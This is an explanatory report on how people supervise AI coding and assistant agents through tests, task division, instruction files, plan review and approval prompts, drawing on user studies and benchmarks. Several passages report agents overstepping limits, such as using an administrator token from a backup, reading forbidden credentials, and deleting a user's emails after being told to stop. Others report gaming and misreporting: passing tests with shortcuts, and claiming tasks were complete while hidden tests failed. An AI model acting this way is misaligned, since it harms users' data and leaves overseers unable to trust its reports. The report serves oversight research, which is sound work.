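TiCoder scores each test by dividing the versions of the code into those that pass and those that fail, then taking the ratio of the smaller group to the larger. If two versions pass and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, the score is zero, because confirming the test would eliminate nothing. It then shows the user the highest-scoring test, asks whether its expected result is right, and discards the versions that contradict the answer.

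Fifteen programmers tried this on three short tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five versions, four of which were faulty ones produced by GPT-3.5. They succeeded in an estimated 40% of tasks when they saw only the code, and in 84% when they first approved or rejected two proposed tests. When they had to supply the tests' expected results themselves, they succeeded in 64%, which was not significantly better than with no tests. The work felt less demanding with either kind of test. Each condition covered only 15 attempts, so the percentages are rough.

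One task shows why writing a test can be harder than approving one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero, so the correct answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3, which made TiCoder discard the correct code. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that users might have approved 3 if the system had proposed it. On the underscore task, however, everyone rejected the wrong results that TiCoder proposed.

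This experiment measured whether people recognized faulty code, which is closer to the catch rate than to the exposure rate. The programmers chose among finished suggestions rather than supervising an agent. In a separate simulation where the user always answered correctly, the system's first suggestion was correct about 46 percentage points more often after up to five questions. Real users make mistakes, so they would probably gain less.

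A test protects only the requirements it covers. Suppose the user's only test for a login fix is that a particular valid password works. The agent could pass it by making the page accept every password, which would be much worse than the original fault. An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass may stop at the first change that satisfies them, even without any intent to cheat. A second test, that the page rejects a wrong password, would catch this shortcut. Neither test would reveal whether the agent had also deleted a colleague's unfinished work.

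The same problem explains how agents in *AM-Bench* could complete so many tasks while breaking unstated rules. In one kind of task, an agent could set all the permissions on a directory correctly, and pass a test of those permissions, but still violate the constraints by reading a forbidden source of login details. Users can turn some limits into tests, such as a check that no file outside the login folder has changed, but a test of the final state can't detect what the agent read.

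Tests can also be too weak to detect the fault they are meant for. One remedy is to run them on work known to be wrong. Schmalbach did this with an agent asked to write a missing test for forged login tokens. A script removed the part of the program that detects forgeries, and the agent's test counted only if it then failed. A user can do something similar by having the agent run a new test before the repair, when it should fail, and again afterward.

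### Handing over smaller pieces

If a user divides a task, they can inspect each piece before the agent builds on it. A wrong guess then takes less work to correct, but the user has to write more requests and know how to divide the work.

The main evidence comes from *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a field study of 19 Microsoft developers who used the coding tool Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in projects they already knew. Some handed over the whole issue at once, while others divided it and gave the agent one part at a time. Developers were satisfied with the result in 16 of 29 issues, excluding four they abandoned for unrelated reasons. Those who worked in pieces succeeded more often, but used an average of 11 prompts per issue instead of seven.

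The developers chose their own approach, so dividing the issues may not explain the difference. Those who worked in pieces also read the existing code in 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for those who handed over the whole issue. They included their own knowledge of the project in 64% of their requests for code changes, compared with 47% for the other group. Either habit could have improved the results. But one developer reported dividing issues that involved many parts of the code and handing over self-contained ones whole. If others did the same, the divided issues were harder, and the comparison understates the benefit. The study counted an issue as a success if the developer was satisfied enough to submit the change, even if it contained a defect the developer hadn't noticed.

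A comparison of two tools seems to favor handing over the whole task. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot and with OpenHands in April and May 2025. In the study, Copilot suggested code and answered questions while the student worked step by step. OpenHands, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, took a description of the task and worked on its own. Students' solutions were correct about 35% more often with OpenHands, and they spent about half as much of their own time.

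However, the study compared two products, not two ways of using one. OpenHands could run programs, fix its own errors and set up the software a task needed, which Copilot could not do alone. Three of the four researchers also worked for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The result shows that a capable agent can help more than the user's close involvement in every step, but a student who gave OpenHands the same task in pieces might have done even better.

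Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet are several generations old, and newer models can probably handle larger tasks before the work needs dividing. GPT-5.6 Luna built 75 of the 100 Upwork projects in a single handover when it had the complete requirements. With current models, filling in missing requirements may often be a better use of the user's time than dividing the work, though nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

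Both user studies measured whether the work got done, so they offer little evidence about harmful actions. Dividing a task into pieces could help users catch more of the errors that build up gradually, such as a series of unwanted edits that the user can see after the first piece. It helps much less with an error that takes one command, such as deleting the live database, because the agent could do that during the first piece, before the user reviews anything.

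## Standing instruction files for coding agents

Some limits, such as never running tests against the live customer database, apply to every task. If people have to repeat such a limit in each request, someone will eventually forget. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md lets the team write the rule once. The file is stored with the code in the project's main folder, so everyone who works on the project shares it. The experiments described below on these files all ran agents without users.

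### What the files contain and when agents read them

For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files, with a median length of 818 words. Zarzycki used language models to sort the contents. On average, about half of a project's statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references such as commands to run. The most common specific subject for a rule was checking the work before declaring it done, which appeared in about half the projects with a file. More than three-quarters of these projects prohibited something, but prohibitions made up only 15.8% of the average project's instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites an earlier count that found security-related content in only 14.8% of 2,303 files.

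Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and loads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders when the agent first opens something there. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the text as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads these instructions along with the user's request, but might not act on the instructions.

Developers have some reason to expect fewer errors when they keep a standing instruction file. Anthropic advises adding a rule when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, so a well-kept file becomes a list of errors the team has already seen. Salle and colleagues found that agents forget limits in long sessions. The file also helps with this, because Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after it summarizes a session.

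A file can also fail to load. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md for personal preferences also stops the agent from reading the team's AGENTS.md. Users can run a command to check which files loaded.

Many projects store instruction files with their code but no other safeguard. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found 2,853 projects that configured a coding agent. Of these, 2,586 had instruction files, but only 42 had hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points and can block an action. The count would have missed any protective settings that developers kept on their own computers.

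### Success, cost and speed

In the best-known experiment, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of reported problems in popular projects, none of which had such a file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without an instruction file and with one that a model had generated. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the task's tests.

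| File and tasks | Average change in success, compared with no file | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 SWE-bench tasks | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Generated file, 138 new tasks | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developers' file, 138 new tasks | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the generated ones. The cost increases were more consistent. Across 138 tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.15 per task without a file, $1.33 with a generated file and $1.30 with the developers' file.

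Accounts of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* differ because Gloaguen and colleagues revised the paper. An earlier abstract reported that instruction files tended to reduce success, another version reported no improvement, and the latest reports that the files do not generally improve success. The gain from developers' files has also shrunk, from about 4 percentage points when The Decoder covered the study in February 2026 to 2.4% now. The estimate that files raise costs by about a fifth has hardly changed.

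Agents with a file ran more tests, searched and read more of the project, and used more of its specialized tools. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap exists because projects that use uv are more likely to mention it. Still, ignored instructions don't explain the lack of improvement, since the agents did the extra work and it rarely turned a failure into a success.

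*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in July 2026 with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each under three conditions: no guidance, the full AGENTS.md, or a set of reference pages to consult when needed. This gave 288 evaluated runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without guidance and 55.6% with either kind of guidance. Codex passed 58.8% without guidance, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the reference pages.

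The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 percentage points. Khatri's explanation for the result comes from runs that narrowly failed, where the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. A description of the project's folders would not have helped it avoid this mistake.

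Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable effect on speed in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.64%), and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 16.58%. They did not score correctness, but they inspected 50 results by hand to confirm that they were genuine attempts.

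This result doesn't contradict the other two on correctness, because an agent can finish sooner without being right more often. The difference in cost is harder to explain, but part of it comes from what the researchers counted. Lulla and colleagues found that agents produced less output, but saw no significant change in total tokens, which include everything the model reads. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the full price of each task, and their agents took more steps.

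The gain in speed may also depend on the file's contents. Khatri found no gain in speed for Codex. Claude Code was about 24% faster with AGENTS.md on one project, where the file contained a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, the agent ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67. This comparison covers only five tasks, but it suggests that a file is most useful when it contains a fact the agent would otherwise be slow to learn.

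### What a passing test leaves out

These studies measured whether the agent solved the task, or how much time and money it used. None counted forbidden actions, and an agent can take a forbidden action and still pass the tests. A rule that prevented the deletion of a live customer table once in every hundred tasks would be very valuable, but it might not change the success rate. The lack of improvement in correctness is therefore not evidence that written prohibitions fail.

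Ordinary benchmarks also miss many smaller violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents given file-management tasks modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases while still appearing to complete the work.

### How often agents follow a routine rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code followed one harmless rule, which was to begin every new or changed function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. The study covered 1,650 sessions, most of them with the rule in a CLAUDE.md file, and used a script to count the functions that had the comment. Without the rule, the agents never added the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to roughly 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons.

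The layout of the instruction file made no detectable difference to compliance. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from the top to the bottom, and added a second file with a contradictory rule. The type of work mattered much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a simple button and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. The odds of compliance are the chance that the agent follows the rule divided by the chance that it doesn't. On average, each further function lowered these odds by 5.6%:

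**odds after *n* more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ**

Under the formula, an agent that starts at 80% compliance (odds of 4) falls to about 69% (odds of 2.25) after ten more functions. Real sessions were less regular, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needs a separate test.

Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's results don't support that for a single rule in files of up to 500 lines, but they may not hold for a file with many rules. In an experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules at once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews the result, reports that by 80 rules almost every essay broke at least one.

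A low rate of full compliance sounds worse than it is, because an essay fails if it breaks even one rule. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in only 1.7% of essays. The older benchmark *AGENTIF* (2025) had about 12 constraints per instruction, and the best model met all of them less than 30% of the time. Meeting each constraint about 90% of the time would produce roughly that result.

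The same arithmetic is more worrying for a single serious prohibition that applies repeatedly. An agent that obeys it 99% of the time still has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 independent occasions. Such a rule would reduce the exposure rate considerably, but a team with a busy agent could still lose its database.

### When the rule is a prohibition

Some open-source projects forbid AI-written contributions, while others accept them if the contributor discloses the use of AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on fixing reported problems in projects with such rules. Excluding AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 3.5% of runs. An agent is therefore unlikely to read a rule in a separate policy document.

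The researchers then copied the relevant rule word for word into AGENTS.md. This raised the share of runs with a truthful disclosure from 37% to 77% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 17% to 60% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenCode with a DeepSeek model did not improve. When the copied rule banned all AI contributions, three of the four agent-model combinations never refused the work, and Codex with GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs.

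Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents follow rules that add a step more readily than rules that require restraint. That may be true, but a total ban is an extreme case of restraint because it conflicts with the user's whole request. An agent told to leave the live database alone can usually still repair the login page, so it has less reason to disobey. The near-zero refusal rates therefore probably understate how well a narrower prohibition would work.

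The closest test of destructive actions is *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026). Dhuri gave three agents small jobs that each offered a forbidden shortcut, such as a destructive administrator command or a password-like token meant for something else. The agents worked with no instruction file, a one-page rules file or a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri switched off the agents' approval prompts and placed a filter in front of the simulated service to block and record forbidden requests.

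At the three boundaries with a filter, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file. These totals are too small to show an effect, and a scripting error prevented any of these runs from taking place without the filter. All five of the runs with attempts used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In one, the agent had the rules file but still sent seven requests to the destructive command, one with an administrator's token from a backup file. It then reported that AGENTS.md required a second person's confirmation, which it did not have.

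Only one result, from the same agent, hints that a written prohibition can work. Without an instruction file, the agent used a token it had found in the project in all five destructive-command runs. When a rule prohibited using credentials it hadn't been given for the task, it tried to use such credentials in one of five runs. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything. But agents asked for confirmation before a destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the rules, compared with 11 without them.

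### Rules that cause errors

Instruction files can introduce errors as well as prevent them. One of Dhuri's rules required a unique key with any request that a program might send again, so that the same payment wouldn't go through twice. Another required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex applied the first rule to parts of the program not mentioned in the tasks, and those parts then rejected ordinary requests without a key. Its average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

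The user would have had trouble noticing the mistake, because Codex had written its own tests to match its reading of the rule. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that the task was complete and all its tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its reading was defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation when a requirement was unclear.

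Rules can also go out of date as the code changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from files that existed before it started. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 cases. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this way, though it usually followed the outdated file when writing new code.

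Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the instruction file stopped the rewrites completely. Claude Code's choices then matched the existing code 94.4% of the time, up from 7.5%, and Codex's did so 88.3% of the time, up from 0.8%. Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run with the added sentence, so a user would have learned that the file needed correcting. The sentence would not suit a team that is deliberately replacing old code, because the file may be right and the code out of date.

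## Reviewing the agent's plan before it starts

Plan review deals with a single request and lets the user object before the agent changes anything, whereas a team writes an instruction file before it knows the next task. Several studies of plan review observed real users, but the best evidence on whether agents follow plans comes from tests without users.

### From request to approved plan

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all offer a plan mode. As *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes it, the agent first explores the project without editing the code. To repair the login page from the earlier example, it would read the files that handle passwords and run commands to trace how data moves between them. It would then draft a plan listing the files it intends to change and how it would change them. The user can ask for revisions or, in some tools, edit the plan directly. Revisions continue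 until the user approves the plan, and then the agent starts work.

Approving a plan doesn't necessarily confine the agent to it. In the system described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the user can approve the plan or send it back for revision. Once the user approves it, the agent can use all its tools, including those for writing files and running commands, whether or not the plan called for them.

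The table shows which errors in the login repair a careful reader could find in the plan.

| Error | Could the user find it in the plan? |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks the page should accept expired passwords | Yes, if the plan describes the intended behavior |
| It intends to rewrite the customer table | Yes, if the plan names the table |
| It doesn't intend to run any tests | Yes, but an omission is easy to overlook |
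| It assumes that no other program uses the login code | Only if the plan states the assumption and the user knows better |
| It runs the right command on the wrong database | Usually not, because plans rarely include exact commands |
| A test fails unexpectedly and the agent improvises | No |

Unstated assumptions are a serious problem even for experienced users. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The rule was buried in another team's documentation. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head."

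Agents that operate websites and desktop programs often run into surprises while working. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Plover* that unexpected dialogs and changing screens can cause such agents to drift from what the user intended. Plan review also comes too late to stop an agent from reading something it shouldn't, because the agent explores the project before presenting its plan.

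### How well people judge plans

Six of the ten practitioners said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or approved them without much review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. This can be a sensible use of time if the work is reversible, but one practitioner reported that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

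*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on plan review with 248 people recruited online. An agent running GPT-3.5-turbo helped each participant with six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. About half could edit the agent's plans, while the rest had to accept them. Within each group, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked. Three of the six starting plans were correct and three were flawed.

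Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They trusted the correct plans in 75–97% of cases, depending on the task and the group, but distrusted the flawed plans in only 3–27%. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve these judgments, and made them slightly worse for the task of setting alarms.

The next table shows how editing affected the plans and the results. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. Ranges cover both the groups that could correct the agent's actions during the work and those that could not.

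| Task | Starting plan | Plan after users could edit | Correct results without plan editing | Correct results with plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
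| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing clearly helped in one task, the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step, so without editing the second never happened. Participants who could edit the plan only had to split the step in two, but about nine in ten still got a wrong result.

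Editing lowered the quality of all three plans that were already correct and significantly reduced the share of correct results for the alarms. Most participants who could edit did so at least once, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. Across all six tasks, giving people control of the plan did not significantly change the share of correct results.

An agent can start with a good plan and still produce a wrong result. For the trip to Japan, the starting plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Only 3–6% of results were correct when participants couldn't intervene while the agent worked, compared with 22–23% when they could. Across the experiment, the agent had a top-rated plan in 717 cases and still produced a wrong result in about a third of them. Almost all of these failures came from a wrong value in an action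 or from an action the system couldn't carry out.

Participants who could edit the plans were less confident in them than those who couldn't, so editing didn't give them a false sense of security. They also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. Participants who controlled neither the plan nor the actions were the most confident.

This experiment probably exaggerates some of the problems. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and the rule of one action per step made the currency plan fail in a way that a current agent's plan would not. Participants earned only five pence for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to study the text. Their misplaced trust is more likely to carry over to current agents. He and colleagues attribute it to plans that look plausible because they are neatly organized and cover most of the request, and newer models write more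 polished plans. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

A better layout might direct users' attention to the parts of a plan that matter. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, which splits a plan into separate parts, including its assumptions and acceptance criteria, and lets the user comment on each one. They compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex in a study of 16 developers, each of whom used both kinds of tool. With Waypoint, the developers made a larger share of their changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, and a smaller share to how the plan was presented. They also spent longer on the review and reported greater control.

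The shift in attention is promising because errors in required behavior matter more than awkward wording. The greater sense of control is weaker evidence, as the earlier permission experiment showed. Users of ordinary plan modes could ask the agent to begin each plan with its assumptions and a list of everything it will change or delete. This would at least give them specific claims to check, though nobody appears to have tested whether it prevents errors.

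### Fewer bad actions, but little better catching

In the study of four oversight strategies introduced earlier, Chen and colleagues examined what happens after the agent starts. The strategies differed in how they divided work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. The plan-based strategies had a lower exposure rate, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did occur.

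A user who has approved a sensible plan may still not recognize a bad action when it appears on the screen. Interviews with the participants and other qualitative evidence suggested that users needed to recognize that a risky moment called for their judgment, as well as have the controls to intervene.

It is less clear how much of the lower exposure came from the users. Agents can do better work just by having a plan, even if nobody reads it. To measure what review adds, a study would have to compare agents whose plans a person reads and edits with agents whose plans nobody reviews. A study by He and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found no overall improvement in results, although its tasks and agent were much simpler.

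Catch rates are also hard to compare across strategies, because users can only catch the problems that come up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attempt 50 obvious bad actions and 50 subtle ones, and users stop 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If plan review prevents 40 of the obvious ones and users remain equally good at spotting each kind, the overall catch rate falls from 50% to 30%.

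| All figures invented | Obvious attempts | Subtle attempts | Caught | Catch rate | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without plan review | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| With plan review | 10 | 50 | 18 | 30% | 42 |

Eight fewer errors take effect even though the catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, so a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean worse supervision. The catch rate could instead rise if planning mainly removed subtle problems. A fair test of catching would show every participant the same bad actions, as the permission experiment did, and a separate test would measure how often planning prevents them. The weak gains in catching that Chen and colleagues found therefore don't prove that planning made users less alert, but they do mean that a user who has reviewed the plan shouldn't count on noticing later errors.

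Chen and colleagues also found that no strategy was best on every measure of users' experience. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on the situation. The researchers conclude that oversight should highlight the moments that need a decision rather than involve the user as much as possible.

### Whether agents keep to the plan

A careful review is of limited use if the agent then departs from the plan. The Reddit reports described earlier include such cases but can't show how often they happen.

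Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research system that repairs software, using four models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code and validate the repair. They scored how closely each run followed it:

**compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)**

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity starts at 1 and falls when the agent adds kinds of work that weren't in the plan. If an agent repairing the login page finds the code and edits it but never tests anything, its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1. Its compliance is the cube root of the product of these three scores, 0.25, which is about 0.63.

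How closely agents followed the plan varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small followed the planned sequence but added other work. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely. On a harder set of tasks, average compliance fell by 13%. Agents tended to follow the plan more closely in successful runs, though easier tasks could explain part of this.

In experiments that changed the plan, removing it lowered the agent's success rate, and substituting a poor plan lowered the rate even more. Adding sensible-sounding phases early in the plan sometimes hurt too, especially when they clashed with how the model normally solved problems, which is another reason for users to be cautious about editing a good plan. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced departures from it and improved success, so a reminder may be worthwhile during a long task.

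The plans were general workflows in the agents' background instructions, and no user had approved them. An agent might follow a detailed plan for a single task either more or less closely than it followed these workflows. The phases are also so broad that an agent could edit the wrong file or delete a customer table while repairing the code and still receive a perfect compliance score. The study is good evidence that agents treat plans as advice, but it doesn't measure how often they go beyond what a user has approved.

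Sometimes an agent should depart from the plan. If it discovers that another program relies on the login code, following the approved plan could break that program, so the agent would do best to stop and return to the user with a revised plan. The terminal agent described earlier can draft a new plan when a test fails, a dependency conflicts or the scope changes. A user could ask for this behavior in the brief, but it depends on the agent noticing the conflict.

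Plan review could even reduce the share of errors users catch if they trust the agent to follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite interviews in which developers sometimes treated the plan as a proxy for the agent's work and spent less effort reviewing the code. Developers who do this could miss errors that first appear during the work, because the finished code may be the only place to find them.

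### Developers who plan first

Experienced developers do a lot of planning. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for about 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. Of the 11 observed developers who were building new features, nine made the design plan themselves and two revised a draft from the agent.

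The developers also limited how much of a plan the agent could carry out at once. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than five or six before they checked the work. Across all 13 developers, the average was 2.1 steps per prompt. One wrote, "Please do just step 1 now." Stopping after each step lets the user notice a departure from the plan before the agent builds on it, which a single approval at the start can't do.

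These developers evidently consider planning worthwhile, but the study didn't compare them with similar developers who skipped it, and it didn't count errors. Nine of the 13 also carefully reviewed every change the agent made, so good results couldn't be credited to the plan alone. The researchers recruited people who were likely having some success with agents, but the survey participants still reported modifying the agent's code about half the time on average.

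A much larger study did compare Cursor users who planned before asking for code with those who didn't, and found that the planners accepted more of what the agent produced. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) attributes the study to Suproteem K. Sarkar of the University of Chicago. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the study used data from 86,665 developers and an analysis of 77,024 messages.

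Acceptance only means that the user decided to keep the code. Less checking can raise the acceptance rate, because users keep defective code that they would have rejected if they had found the defect. Silent defects also raise it. In the same data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. The designers' tasks may have been easier, but it is at least as likely that they were less able to spot defects.

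The study also found that companies merged 39% more code each week after the agent became Cursor's default, with no significant change in how often they reverted it. The revert rate is somewhat better evidence of quality than acceptance. But the study compares companies with and without access to the agent, so it doesn't show whether planning helped. Companies also revert only the errors that someone notices and decides to undo. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), another study of Cursor, found a lasting increase in code complexity and in warnings from automated code-checking tools. Code can therefore become harder to maintain without more reverts.

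Experienced developers both planned first more often and accepted more, so experience could also explain part of the gap in acceptance between planners and other users. Years of experience alone are unlikely to explain a large gap, however. Each additional 6.6 years (one standard deviation) went with a 6% higher acceptance rate and a 1.6-percentage-point higher chance of planning first. If one user in ten planned first, planners would average only about a year more experience than the others, which would raise their acceptance rate by roughly 1%.

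Users' knowledge of the particular task could explain much more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do. A language model rated each user's expertise at the task and judged whether the session succeeded. Among sessions with similar work, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

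A developer who knows the project well can write a better plan, choose more suitable tasks for the agent and explain corrections more clearly. These advantages would make planning look effective even if the written plan added nothing. The expertise ratings can't separate the effect of planning from that of expertise, because they partly depended on how precisely the user gave directions, which is itself a briefing habit. Doing so would require randomly assigning similar developers to plan or not plan the same tasks, then counting the defects and out-of-scope changes in the finished work.

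## Permission rules and approval prompts

An approval prompt can show the user the exact command that a plan left out, and the software doesn't run the command until the user answers. Writing "ask me first" in the request is weaker, because it works only if the agent obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

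Answering a prompt for every action can take up much of the time that delegation should save. A permission checker or a set of standing rules can reduce the number of prompts. In August 2026, Yan's experiment, introduced earlier, compared both with approval of every action. The participants were real people, but the agent followed a script.

### Three arrangements on the same simulated day

Yan recruited the participants, all US residents, online and paid each $10 for about 11 minutes. They supervised an assistant that sorted their inbox and calendar, arranged their travel to the airport and finished their trip plans. The task required 11 actions, including booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven other actions were out of scope, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

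One group chose whether to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had classified every action in advance. It could allow an action or refer it to the user, but not block it. It allowed eight and referred ten, including all seven that were out of scope. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

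| | User approves every action | Checker refers some actions | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope actions that went through, per person (of 7) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

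The percentages in the second row are catch rates. After adjustment, the catch rate was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between rules and the checker was 14.5 points, but this was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The groups that blocked more still let through most of the required actions. The rate was 94.1% for participants who approved each action, 96.9% for those with the checker, and also high for those with rules. Compared with approving each action, the rules saved each person about seven prompts but did not reliably save time, because participants had to set the rules first. That setup time would matter less over weeks of use.

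### Why the rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is at work, though it looks like a cautious middle setting.

There were 245 out-of-scope actions across the 35 participants. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 prompted the user for approval, and users approved 133 (66.8%), which made up most of the 148 that went through. If users had approved these prompts at the same rate as the group that saw every action (40.3%), only about 95 out-of-scope actions would have gone through. That is 2.7 per person, about the same as in that group. The extra errors therefore came from users' answers to the prompts, not from actions that ran without a prompt.

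The next table shows how often users approved each out-of-scope action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Out-of-scope action | User approves every action | Checker refers some actions | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
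| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column could be misleading, because the strictest users may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But that can't explain the whole difference. Even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of out-of-scope actions went through in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group prompted for every action.

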